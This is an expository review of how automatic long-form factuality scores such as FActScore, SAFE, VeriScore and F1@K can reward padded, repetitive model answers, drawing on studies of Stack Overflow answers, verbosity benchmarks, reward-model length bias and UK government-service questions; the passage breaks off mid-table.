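# Verbosity and restatement in language model answers, and why automatic factuality scores can reward them

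## How factuality scores count claims, and how padding changes the count

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions in running text, and their answers are often longer than what people write on the same subject. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had twelve models write biographies of 500 people and compared them with human-written entries from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. The human entries held 29 separate facts on average. GPT-4's biographies held 61 and ChatGPT's 37. (The habit is not universal: three versions of Alpaca, an open model, stopped at about 17.)

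A longer answer can tell its reader more, but it can also be verbose, repeating itself or adding true remarks that nobody asked for. Verbosity wastes the reader's time, and it also affects research. Most automatic tests of whether a long answer is factual count its statements, so a change in the number of statements can change the result even when the reader learns nothing new.

Researchers automate these tests because checking by hand is expensive. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography and estimated that having people check their 6,500 texts would have cost $26,000. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, later reported that the automatic version of the same test cost about two cents an answer.

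### From an answer to a score

A splitter, usually a language model, breaks the answer into claims, each a short statement that can be checked by itself. (Some papers call these "atomic facts" or "subclaims".) A search step fetches evidence for each claim from Wikipedia or the web, and a verifier, also usually a language model, decides whether the evidence supports the claim. The score is the share of claims that are supported. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes this routine as the basis of most work on the factuality of long answers.

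Splitting sentences into separate facts is useful because sentences are often partly right. Min and colleagues found a mix of supported and unsupported facts in 40% of ChatGPT's sentences. One answer in their tests said the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen on November 25th, 2023, but Wikipedia gives November 2020. A single score for the whole sentence would mark it wrong, while splitting it gives credit for the citizenship and marks only the date wrong.

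Write $S$ for the number of supported claims in an answer, $N$ for the number of unsupported ones and $T = S + N$ for all of them. Factual precision is

$$P = \frac{S}{T} = \frac{S}{S+N}.$$

Precision on its own favours caution, since an answer that consists of one safe fact gets a perfect 1.0. Hence the interest in recall, which in most fields means the share of the things worth finding that a system found. For long answers this runs into a practical obstacle, which *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) sets out: in most cases nobody can write down every claim that an ideal answer should contain. Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, put a single number in place of the missing list. They choose a target $K$, the number of supported claims beyond which a reader is assumed to want no more, and define recall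 at $K$ as

$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right).$$

Their combined measure, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K},$$

with a value of 0 when the answer has no supported claims. A harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller of its two inputs, so an answer cannot make up for poor recall with excellent precision. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes that a high F1@K takes an answer that is both highly factual and sufficiently detailed. That is right if "detailed" means having many supported claims. Whether it also means having many different facts is where the trouble starts.

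A little algebra helps with what follows. As long as $S$ is no larger than $K$, putting the definitions of $P$ and $R_K$ into the formula leaves

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{T+K}.$$

The only properties of an answer that affect its score are its numbers of supported and unsupported claims. Each supported claim adds two to the numerator and one to the denominator, and each unsupported claim adds one to the denominator.

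### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Three methods established this way of scoring. They differ in ways that decide how much padding each one lets through.

FActScore, from 2023, reports precision only. Min and colleagues tested it on biographies with Wikipedia as the evidence, because biographies consist mostly of checkable statements and Wikipedia covers many people. Every claim carries equal weight, whether it gives a person's profession or the name of a minor film. The score excludes cases where the model declines to answer, and it does not penalize an answer for having few facts. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of claims next to the score.

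The original study's one guard against irrelevant material was an "Irrelevant" label, which human annotators could give a claim instead of marking it supported or unsupported. The published figures show that claims with this label counted against the answer. For PerplexityAI, a chatbot with web search, the breakdown was 64.9% supported, 11.1% not supported, 14.8% irrelevant and 9.3% refusals. Dividing 64.9 by the 90.7% that were not refusals gives the published score of 71.5%. Without the irrelevant claims in the denominator, the score would have been about 85%. The automatic version has no such label. In its main variants, a model reads retrieved passages and a claim, then answers whether the claim is true or false.

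SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. They paired it with LongFact, a set of prompts written by GPT-4 on 38 topics. After splitting an answer into claims, SAFE adds two steps. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone ("the film" becomes the film's title), then drops claims that are irrelevant to the question, so they don't affect the score. LongFact scores usually use a large $K$. *FactAlign* (2024), which follows the SAFE procedure, reports F1@100 and adds to every prompt a request for as many details and examples as possible.

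Short answers are unlikely to score well against a target of 100 supported claims. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 190 LongFact prompts in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* Its answers averaged 46 claims, about 31 of them supported, and its F1@100 was 0.41. If all 46 claims had been supported, an answer of that length would still have scored only 0.63.

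In *VERISCORE*, which came a few months after SAFE, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected that the two earlier methods extract everything, including opinions, examples and personal anecdotes that no search could confirm. Their splitter keeps only verifiable claims, which describe an event or a state in the real world. It uses the neighbouring sentences as context, so no separate rewriting step is necessary. The verifier checks each claim against up to ten Google results. For each type of question, $K$ is the median number of claims per answer across all the models tested: 32 for LongFact, 26 for biographies and 11 for everyday chatbot conversations.

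VeriScore deliberately has no relevance check, because Song and colleagues found that SAFE's check removed valid, verifiable claims. Zhao and colleagues also dropped the check, because they had not seen completely irrelevant statements in model answers. That may hold for GPT-4o, the capable model they tested, on simple requests. But Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the long answers from smaller models, so omitting the check can let irrelevant claims count toward the score. Amatya's team then tried a relevance filter of their own, and two of them checked a sample of 300 claims by hand. Where the two agreed, the filter was correct for about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so it too discarded relevant claims.

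| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search, by default five queries per claim | Google Search, up to ten results per claim |
| Claims the splitter keeps | All | All, each rewritten to stand alone | Verifiable claims only |
| Relevance check | By human annotators; none in the automatic version | Yes, drops irrelevant claims | None |
| Choice of K | No K | Set by the user, for example 100 | Median claim count of the tested models |
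| Short answers | No penalty; refusals left out | Low recall | Low recall |

The change of evidence also matters for padding. Zhao and colleagues describe a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that includes the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore marks the claim unsupported because Flaherty's Wikipedia page does not mention the director. Zhao and colleagues count this as an error, which it is if the score is meant to judge truth. But the claim also tells the reader very little about Flaherty. Restricting the evidence to the subject's page crudely filters out irrelevant claims, but it also rejects many relevant facts that the page omits. Using web search removes both effects. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biography claims against both sources, the subject's Wikipedia article supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported.

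These methods are still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 splitting and verifying the claims. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) uses a modified FActScore to score answers, including some from GPT-5. Amatya and colleagues use VeriScore for their long-form comparison. The models used to split and verify claims have improved greatly since 2023, but the scores are still calculated the same way.

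### Restatement, fine splitting and filler

Suppose someone asks when Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize, and a model replies that she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. That answer is complete, but the model could pad it in three ways that raise the claim count without telling the reader anything useful.

*Restatement* says again what the question, the source or the answer itself has already said: "The 1911 chemistry prize went to Marie Curie."

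*Fine splitting* turns one statement into several smaller claims that together carry no more information: "Curie won a prize. The prize was a Nobel Prize. It was for chemistry. Curie won it in 1911."

*Filler* is true and does not help to answer the question: "The Nobel Prizes bear the name of Alfred Nobel."

From here on, "padding" means any of these. Padding does not change an answer's useful coverage, which is the set of distinct and relevant facts it gives the reader.

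Restatement also occurs in ordinary output. Amatya and colleagues show a biography of Jessie Mae Brown Beavers from which VeriScore's splitter extracted two claims that differ only by a typo, that Beavers "was a community leader" and that she "was an community leader". The verifier passed both, and each counted as one supported claim. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, attribute this kind of double counting to splitting an answer one sentence at a time. A splitter that processes a single sentence has no information about the earlier ones. They report that the problem is worst in articles with an overview, a body and a summary, and that repetition becomes more frequent as the text gets longer.

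The verifier also checks each claim separately, so it doesn't detect the repetition either. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) found a more serious consequence of this. A model wrote a biography of Dick Hanley that combined the birth date of a swimmer with the death date of a football coach, both of that name. Each claim was true of some Dick Hanley, so the paragraph had a FActScore of 100%, even though the person it described never existed.

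Fine splitting is different because the splitter can do it even to a concise sentence. Song and colleagues give an example of four claims from SAFE about Longwood House: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world.

Anyone who knows the last of these knows the other three. They make four claims all the same.

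There is no natural point at which to stop splitting a sentence into claims. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) give the example of a sentence about California and New York banning plastic bags. It splits sensibly into one claim per state, but it could be split further into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Metropolitansky and Larson leave the fineness of claims out of their quality criteria for this reason, and because earlier studies had not found that finer claims consistently improve fact-checking.

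The score therefore depends partly on the splitter. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) reports that the same text can get a different FActScore when a different method splits it into claims. Two models' scores are comparable only if the same splitter processed both models' answers and treats their prose styles alike. It may, for example, handle long compound sentences differently from bullet points.

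Wan and colleagues checked the claims that SAFE had extracted from one 19-sentence answer and judged 39 of 57 cases faulty, counting redundant, vague, empty and missing claims. One answer is too small a sample to give a reliable rate. On a larger set of 400 answers, both SAFE and VeriScore scored too high. A variant of F1@K was 0.79 with human-corrected claims and verdicts, compared with 0.96 from SAFE and 0.90 from VeriScore. Some of that excess must come from the verifiers and some from the splitters, but the totals do not separate the two.

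### When extra claims raise the score

Take an answer with $T$ claims, $S$ of them supported, and add $a$ more claims of which $b$ are supported. Precision goes up exactly when

$$\frac{S+b}{T+a} > \frac{S}{T}.$$

Multiplying out gives $bT > aS$, which is the same as

$$\frac{b}{a} > \frac{S}{T}.$$

Adding claims to an answer raises its precision exactly when the share of added claims that are supported is higher than the share among the claims already there. In the same way, a student with a 75% average can raise it by scoring above 75% on an easy test.

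A writer can easily raise the supported share of padding by choosing what to repeat. Repeating a true claim adds another supported claim, provided the verifier is consistent, and so raises any precision score below 100%. Adding obvious facts works nearly as well. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case, a biography that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and gets a perfect precision score. Adding new information is riskier. Min and colleagues found that facts late in a biography were considerably less accurate than facts near its beginning.

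F1@K has a looser condition. Using the short form of the formula, and staying below the cap on recall, the added claims raise the score when

$$\frac{b}{a} > \frac{S}{T+K},$$

and the right-hand side is exactly half of the current F1@K. The added material does not need to be more accurate than the rest of the answer. It can be a good deal worse.

Suppose an answer has 8 claims, 6 of them supported, and $K$ is 20. Precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and recall is 6/20, or 0.30, so F1@K is 12/28, or 0.43. Here is how various changes to the answer affect its score.

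| Change to the answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall at 20 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| One true claim split into four | 11 | 9 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| One false claim split into four false ones | 11 | 6 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| The whole answer stated twice | 16 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Twelve restatements of one true claim | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
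| Twelve true filler claims | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Twelve new, true and relevant facts | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Twelve new claims, three of them true | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The three rows at 0.90 are the heart of the problem. One answer has tripled the number of true and relevant facts it offers. Another has said the same thing thirteen times. Their scores are identical on all three measures. (The filler row assumes a method without a relevance check. SAFE's check, if it worked perfectly, would return that answer to 0.43.)

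Splitting one true claim into four raises F1@K from 0.43 to 0.58, and as the Longwood House list shows, this can happen without any change to the text. Splitting a false claim magnifies the error if every piece is false, but often some pieces are true. For example, "Teixeira became an American citizen in 2023" contains a true part, which is counted separately in a finer split. This partial credit was the original argument for splitting, and it also raises the score.

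Stating the whole answer twice is the least artificial of these changes, because models do something similar whenever they open with an overview and close with a recap. The repetition doubles the counts of both true and false claims, so precision stays the same, but F1@K rises from 0.43 to 0.67. Measuring precision alone would miss this effect.

The last row shows how loose the F1@K condition is. Three quarters of the new claims are false, precision falls from 0.75 to 0.45, and the reader is plainly worse off, yet F1@K rises slightly. A higher $K$ loosens the condition further. At $K = 100$, adding new claims would raise the score of the same 8-claim answer even if only one in 17 of them was true.

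The cap on recall partly limits how much padding can raise the score. Once an answer has $K$ supported claims, recall stays at 1 and F1@K becomes $2P/(1+P)$, which depends on precision alone. Gains in recall can then no longer offset the precision lost to unsupported claims. Restating true claims still raises the score, but the gains get small.

Wei and colleagues state as a limitation that F1@K assumes an answer does not contain repeated facts. One remedy is deduplication, which counts claims with the same meaning only once. In the 8-claim example, it would merge the thirteen versions of one claim and restore the score of 0.43. How well deduplication works depends on where one looks for duplicates. Metropolitansky and Larson removed duplicates within each sentence and lost only 452 of the 73,681 claims extracted by four methods, but this approach cannot find a claim repeated in a different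 sentence.

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) goes further than most and filters claims for relevance, then for redundancy. The redundancy filter is there partly because claims that a model has rewritten to stand alone in earlier steps often overlap. This filter, too, takes the claims of one sentence at a time, so it should catch overlap within a sentence, as in the Longwood House example, but miss a closing recap.

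### What recall at K leaves out

Recall at $K$ depends only on the number of supported claims and the target $K$, so any $K$ supported claims earn full recall, whatever they are about. Removing duplicate claims would not turn it into ordinary recall, because the formula still would not compare the answer with a list of expected facts.

Min and colleagues give a short model-written biography of Mary I of England as an example of high precision and low recall. It covers Mary's parents, the annulment of their marriage, her exclusion from the succession and the reign of Edward VI, but never explains how she got back into the line of succession and became queen. A human reader sees the gap at once, but recall at $K$ would reflect only that the text is short. Another dozen true claims about Mary's parents would probably raise it more than the missing explanation would, since the explanation might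 take only two or three claims.

VeriScore sets $K$ from the answers of the models under test, so an answer's recall depends on how much the other models wrote. Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K "favors longer outputs" and that a model which keeps to the point will score lower if its competitors add auxiliary information. This likely affected two versions of GPT-3.5 in their results. One averaged 8.6 sentences per answer and scored 43.5, while the other averaged 16 and scored 56.0, a gap that Song and colleagues attribute to recall. If models become wordier, $K$ rises and the same concise answer scores lower than before.

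To measure how much the choice of $K$ can change a score, Amatya and colleagues rescored one fixed set of biographies with the values of $K$ that different pools of models produced. The untrained base model scored 0.44 with $K$ at 5 and 0.33 with $K$ at 29. The value of 5 came from a pool that included five variants of a model whose training had reduced its answers to about one word. That model's results also show why precision is not enough by itself. In the main comparison, it had the highest precision on biographies of any model tested, but it averaged only 0.4 supported claims per answer and had the lowest F1@K.

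Papers also compute $K$ differently. Song and colleagues use the median number of extracted claims, while *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims, which is normally lower. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) drops the target, calling it a "semi-arbitrary constant", and reports the plain number of supported claims as its measure of detail. This count is more transparent but also more exposed to padding, because it has no cap. The paper adds a separate judgment of helpfulness, partly to catch answers that are correct but irrelevant.

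The alternative is to write at least part of the list. *Beyond Precision* (2026) has a model compile reference facts from documents retrieved for the question, and measures recall as the share of those facts that the answer covers. Mentioning Mary's parents a second time therefore doesn't raise recall.

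## Technical questions: model answers beside accepted human answers

On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the person who asked a question can mark one reply as accepted, usually because it solved the problem. Researchers can compare this human-written answer with a model's answer to the same question. *When LLMs Over-Answer* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for hardware description languages, which engineers use to specify digital circuits. The two main ones are Verilog and VHDL.

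Hu and colleagues took 6,246 questions with accepted answers from the site's public archive of June 2025. About half were debugging questions and a third were conceptual. The rest asked for new code or for improvements to existing code. The researchers sampled 363 questions in the same proportions and randomly assigned each to GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.1, DeepSeek-V4 or Qwen3.5. The model received the title and text of the post and no instructions about length or style.

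Nineteen hardware engineers with one to three years of experience then judged the answers. For redundancy, they noted whether the part of an answer that directly addresses the question contained repeated, overlapping or off-topic solutions. For conciseness, they noted whether the answer avoided unnecessary background, summaries and irrelevant extensions.

They flagged 65.7% of the model answers as redundant, compared with 4.4% of the accepted answers, and 69.1% as verbose, compared with 5.8%. Yet they found the model's answer more readable for 58.3% of the questions and the human answer more readable for 35.1%, with ties on the rest. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the model's fluent, well-organized prose.

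"Redundant" covers more than restatement here. In one debugging example, a model offered three solutions to a VHDL compile error. It corrected a mismatched name, diagnosed a mismatched signal width, and then gave a full block of corrected code containing both repairs. Hu and colleagues' automatic trimming system removed the code block because it only combined the other two solutions, though an engineer might well have wanted to paste it in. In other answers, the surplus consists of different fixes, any one of which might be enough. GPT-5.4 averaged 5.5 separate core answers per question, and the other three models averaged between 3.2 and 4.0. Deduplication would not remove these extra fixes, because five working fixes are five distinct facts, even if the engineer needs only one.

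Even with extra solutions, the model answers often left out some or all of the accepted one. Only 50.7% fully covered the core of the accepted answer, 41.3% covered part of it, and 7.7% missed it. Hu and colleagues warn against reading this as an error rate, because a problem can have several good solutions. Judging from its formula, F1@K would not detect such a gap, but it would count the claims in the extra solutions. Hu and colleagues did not run a factuality score or count claims, though other researchers have done so for questions about government services.

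Redundancy and verbosity were worst when the question asked for new code and mildest for conceptual questions. Debugging answers were also highly redundant. The sample contains only about 37 requests for new code, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The number of core answers didn't follow this pattern. Gemini-3.1 gave 3.5 per conceptual question and only 2.5 per request for code. Perhaps several points in a conceptual answer add up to one explanation, whereas a reader given several versions of a circuit has to choose between them.

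### How fair the comparison is

The questionnaire labelled each answer as human or model, so an engineer who expected chatbots to ramble could have flagged their answers more readily. That bias alone probably doesn't explain a gap of more than 60 percentage points. Most questions had a single rater. A second person relabelled a subset and agreed 91.5% of the time, which suggests that the judgments are repeatable, but both raters could have shared the same bias.

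Selection is a bigger concern because every human answer in the set had been accepted, and earlier research cited by Hu and colleagues lists conciseness among the qualities that make acceptance more likely. People who write on Stack Overflow also know its norms, while the models were given no indication that a fix without explanation would be enough.

The human answers also benefit from hindsight. The asker can try an answer before accepting it, but a model has to reply before anyone knows which fix will work. If someone tried all five of GPT-5.4's suggestions and kept only the one that worked, the result would also look concise. The study therefore compares a typical model answer with a human answer that has already passed a test. A reader who sees both will find more padding in the model's answer, but the difference overstates how much more concise people are in general.

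Some readers want the added explanation. The raters were early in their careers, and Hu and colleagues accept that more senior engineers might judge differently which content is core and which is redundant. The readability result also implies that many of the engineers who flagged padding found the padded answer easier to read.

An older comparison had a similar result. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) judged 77% of 517 ChatGPT answers verbose, although the ChatGPT answers averaged 266 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the accepted human answers averaged 214. The ChatGPT answers were only about a quarter longer, so the verdict must have depended on their content as well as their length. That version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a now obsolete model whose answers were short by later standards.

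### Questions with a short sufficient answer

One way around the selection problem is to ask questions whose sufficient answer is obvious. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, built a test called YapBench from 304 such prompts and wrote a minimal answer for each. There are 126 factual questions ("Who wrote 1984?") and 118 requests for a single line of code. The other 60 prompts are empty or ambiguous messages, such as the bare number 42, where a brief request for clarification is enough. If a model's answer has $L$ characters and the minimal answer has $B$, the excess is

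$$\max(0,\; L - B).$$

Borisov and colleagues report the median excess for each type of prompt. They tested 76 models and model settings available at the end of 2025.

On the factual questions, the median excess was 8.5 characters for GPT-5, about 50 for GPT-5.2, about 51 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 303 for DeepSeek-V3.2. It reached 1,126 for one setting of Qwen-Plus. An excess of around 50 characters is roughly what a model adds by answering in a full sentence that repeats the words of the question. For example, "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter." is 43 characters longer than "Jupiter". Few readers would mind the extra words, and a splitter would still extract one claim.

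An extra 300 characters leaves room for more claims. When asked about the largest planet, DeepSeek-V3.2 named Jupiter, added its diameter, mass and composition and the age of the Great Red Spot, then named Jupiter again at the end. Borisov and colleagues describe the additions as factually consistent. A factuality score without a relevance check would therefore count several supported claims in this answer and one in the one-word answer.

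The models differed even more in length on requests for code. Grok 4's answers were a median of 2 characters longer than the minimal answer, GPT-5.2's were 21 longer and Claude Sonnet 4.5's about 442 longer. Asked for the command that shows the state of a Git repository, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the command, sample output and several variants. Some capable models add almost nothing, so the extra length is not a by-product of capability. Borisov and colleagues attribute it to training after the initial learning from text.

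The least verbose model overall was GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023. Newer models tended to be wordier across the 57 with known release dates, but the correlation was weak (0.21). YapBench does not check whether answers are correct, and it relies on its makers' judgment of what counts as a sufficient answer. That judgment is hard to dispute when the question asks for a capital city or a command to count lines.

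### What the extra text consists of

Character counts don't distinguish an explanation from a repeated sentence. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) classified the text itself. They were interested in energy use, which rises with the length of a model's output, and they used five sets of mostly factual questions. Two of the researchers assigned each stretch of text in 500 answers from ten models to one of six categories.

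| Category | What it covers | Share of text |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal answer | A direct answer, right or wrong | About 42% |
| Additional helpful information | Context beyond what the question asked | About 21% |
| Irrelevant information | Text unrelated to the question, including runaway output | About 18% |
| Explanation | Reasoning steps and justification | About 11.5% |
| Conversation | Politeness and offers of more help | About 5% |
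| Redundant information | Closing summaries and rephrasings | The remainder, about 2% |

The share of redundant text is surprisingly small given the hardware study, and there are reasons to distrust it. Poddar and colleagues ran the models with a setting that discourages repeated words, which suppressed some of the redundancy they were measuring. The two annotators also disagreed most about this category, particularly where the answer, added information and repetition were mixed together. Finally, most of the questions had short answers, which leave less to summarize than a debugging session does.

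Newer models still give repetitive answers. In *Beyond Correctness*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 25 model configurations on questions about images and looked for four faults in the final answers. The two dominant faults were unnecessary repetition and visible draft reasoning. They chose prompts that tend to provoke these faults, so their results don't show how often repetition occurs in ordinary use.

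The large share of irrelevant text in the table also depends partly on which models Poddar and colleagues tested. Much of it came from Phi-3 and Llama 3, which are older open models. Answers from the GPT and Gemma models consisted mostly of the minimal answer, with a moderate amount of added information. The newer models in the set gave more additional information and explanation than the older ones. This pattern fits the hardware engineers' complaints better than runaway output does.

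These categories affect a claim count differently. "I hope that helps!" contains nothing to check, so VeriScore's splitter should skip it, whereas added information and explanation are mostly checkable statements. Poddar and colleagues' example of additional helpful information is an answer that names Paris as the capital of France and then calls it a centre of art and culture. The second claim is mildly useful to someone planning a trip and filler to someone doing a crossword, but it is equally well supported in both cases.

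### Why models write this way

After training a language model on text, developers usually train it further on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores each answer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. If the chosen answers are longer on average, the reward model can learn to use length as a proxy for quality.

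*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that long answers are over-represented among the chosen answers in preference data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent difference in length, but one too small to predict individual choices. People also often choose the shorter answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) draws a test set from real chatbot votes in which the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and at least as heavily formatted.

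A preference for longer answers need not be a mistake, because longer answers often contain more. In the original comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer text was the better one 99.3% of the time. The researchers then reversed which text in each pair was longer and asked annotators to judge the pairs again. This could not isolate a bias toward length, because lengthening a text may also add useful analysis.

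Correcting reward models for length has had mixed results. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words) and a padded correct answer of about 480 words. An unbiased model should prefer each correct answer to the wrong one equally often. The oldest model barely beat chance when the answers were similar in length, but it readily chose the padded correct answer. Several newer models, whose makers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

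*Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier work that found a similar problem. Two methods of removing the length preference lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. So some reward models no longer always favour longer answers.

Developers also use language models as judges to pick the better of two answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tried to separate a preference for length from a preference for completeness. One set of 50 pairs matched an answer with an expanded version, written to add elaboration but no new facts. The expanded versions averaged 178 words and the originals 64. Another 25 pairs matched a full answer with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer text was more complete. A judge that goes by length alone would choose the longer text in both sets, while one that goes by content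 would choose it only in the second.

For the expansion pairs, the score in the table is the share of verdicts favoring the longer text minus the share favoring the shorter one, so a positive score means a preference for length.

| Judge | Expansion pairs, plain prompt | Expansion pairs, step-by-step prompt | Expansion pairs, combined prompt | Chose the complete answer, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
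| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

All five judges nearly always recognized the complete answer, but Llama and the two Gemini models also favoured longer text that was no more informative. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only judge that clearly penalized filler, and the penalty was small (−0.12 on 50 pairs, a net difference of six verdicts).

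Claude Sonnet 4's resistance to filler also depended on the prompt. When Soumik asked for step-by-step analysis, or combined that with a scoring rubric and a second run in the opposite order, the model leaned towards the longer text like the others. The combined prompt also brought its verdicts closest to human votes on a separate benchmark, raising agreement from 58% to 69.5%. A developer who tunes a judge to match human votes could therefore make it less resistant to filler without noticing.

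In 16 of the 50 expansion pairs, the text that was supposed to be expanded was shorter than the original, so the longer text was not the padded one. The scores still measure a preference for length, but they measure a preference for filler less precisely. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Models also write more when they are unsure, so training on preferences does not fully explain their verbosity. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) gave 14 models questions with reference answers of at most three tokens and asked for a single phrase if possible. They counted any answer over three tokens as verbose. GPT-4o exceeded that limit in 29% of cases on average, and in half of cases when the questions were about whole books and film scripts.

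Zhang and colleagues scored each answer by the share of the reference answer's words that it contained. This method, if anything, favours long answers, but verbose answers still scored lower than concise ones. On questions about research papers, concise answers averaged 63% and verbose ones 42%, and the gap across all five datasets was 12 points. Measures of the models' uncertainty also rose with answer length. A later section covers whether long answers also have lower factual precision, claim by claim.

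Zhang and colleagues suggest that uncertainty can make a model's answers longer because of how it chooses words. A model writes one token at a time, choosing among candidates by their probabilities. The token that begins the answer stands out when the model is confident, but when it isn't, the probabilities are flatter and a safe token, such as the first word of the question, may be the most probable. A sentence can't end there, so the model has to keep writing. They base this explanation on individual examples, and the link between length and error could also arise because hard questions cause both.

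One pattern they found is enumeration, in which a model lists several answers, apparently to include the right one. Asked which costumes some teenagers in a story had to wear, a model answered with a pig, a donkey and a rabbit. The reference answer was bunny costumes. The lists of alternative fixes in the hardware study look much the same. Uncertainty about the cause of a bug would be a natural reason for them, but Hu and colleagues did not measure how confident the models were.

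## Questions about government services: extra claims and finer splitting

Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, counted the claims in model answers about British public services such as benefits, taxes and driving tests. They collected the text of 2,781 pages from the UK government website gov.uk and used Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model, to write questions and answers from each page. The questions imitate posts on forums such as Reddit, and each comes with a profile of the person asking, including age, region and income. The dataset, CitizenQuery-UK, has 22,066 question-answer pairs.

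A model therefore wrote the reference answers too. Unlike the Stack Overflow studies, which compared models with people, this one compares models answering from memory with another model that was given the right page and told to be concise. The reference answers average 499 characters, or about 80 words.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, does both the splitting and the verifying. It splits each reference answer into reference facts in advance, then splits the tested model's answer into claims and checks whether the reference facts support each one. Majithia and colleagues did not use whole gov.uk pages as evidence because those pages address many readers at once, with one rule for people under 18 and another for people who are not British citizens. Only a strong verifier could work out which conditions apply to the person asking.

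Under this choice, a true remark from another gov.uk page counts as unsupported if the reference answer leaves it out. Filler should therefore lower the score here, whereas VeriScore would credit it.

The score is F1@K, with $K$ set to the number of reference facts for each question. Majithia and colleagues also measure verbosity as the number of claims in the answer minus the number of reference facts:

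$$\Delta K = T - K.$$

### More supported claims than reference facts

They tested 11 models, most of them on 7,355 questions and the OpenAI chatbot models on 500. The models declined to answer at most 1.4% of the time. These are the results for eight of them when the prompt contained no example answers. (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have released newer models since.)

| Model | Mean F1@K | Median F1@K | Extra claims per answer |
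|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.8725 | 0.9231 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.8465 | 0.9231 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8423 | 0.9231 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.8286 | 0.9231 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.8150 | 0.8966 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8104 | 0.9564 | 14.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.7968 | 0.9333 | 11.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.7450 | 0.8571 | 5.7 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest mean score and the most extra claims, but there is no simple trend across the models. Majithia and colleagues call the relationship between verbosity and score indeterminate.

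Claude 4.5 Haiku's two figures are hard to reconcile with a strict check against a short reference. Recall at $K$ cannot exceed 1, so F1@K cannot exceed $2P/(1+P)$. Turning that around gives a minimum for precision:

$$P \ge \frac{F_1@K}{2 - F_1@K} = \frac{0.8725}{1.1275} \approx 0.77.$$

On average, then, the verifier accepted at least 77% of the claims in an answer. Majithia and colleagues don't report the average number of reference facts. If it were 10, the average answer from Claude 4.5 Haiku would have 26.6 claims, and the verifier would have accepted about 20 of them based on those 10 facts.

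Ten reference facts may be slightly too few. One published reference answer, about booking a driving theory test, is almost exactly average in length and splits into about 14 facts. The table shows the calculation for different numbers of reference facts.

| Reference facts | Claude 4.5 Haiku: claims | Claude 4.5 Haiku: supported, at least | Gemini 3 Flash: claims | Gemini 3 Flash: supported, at least |
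|---|---|---|---|---|
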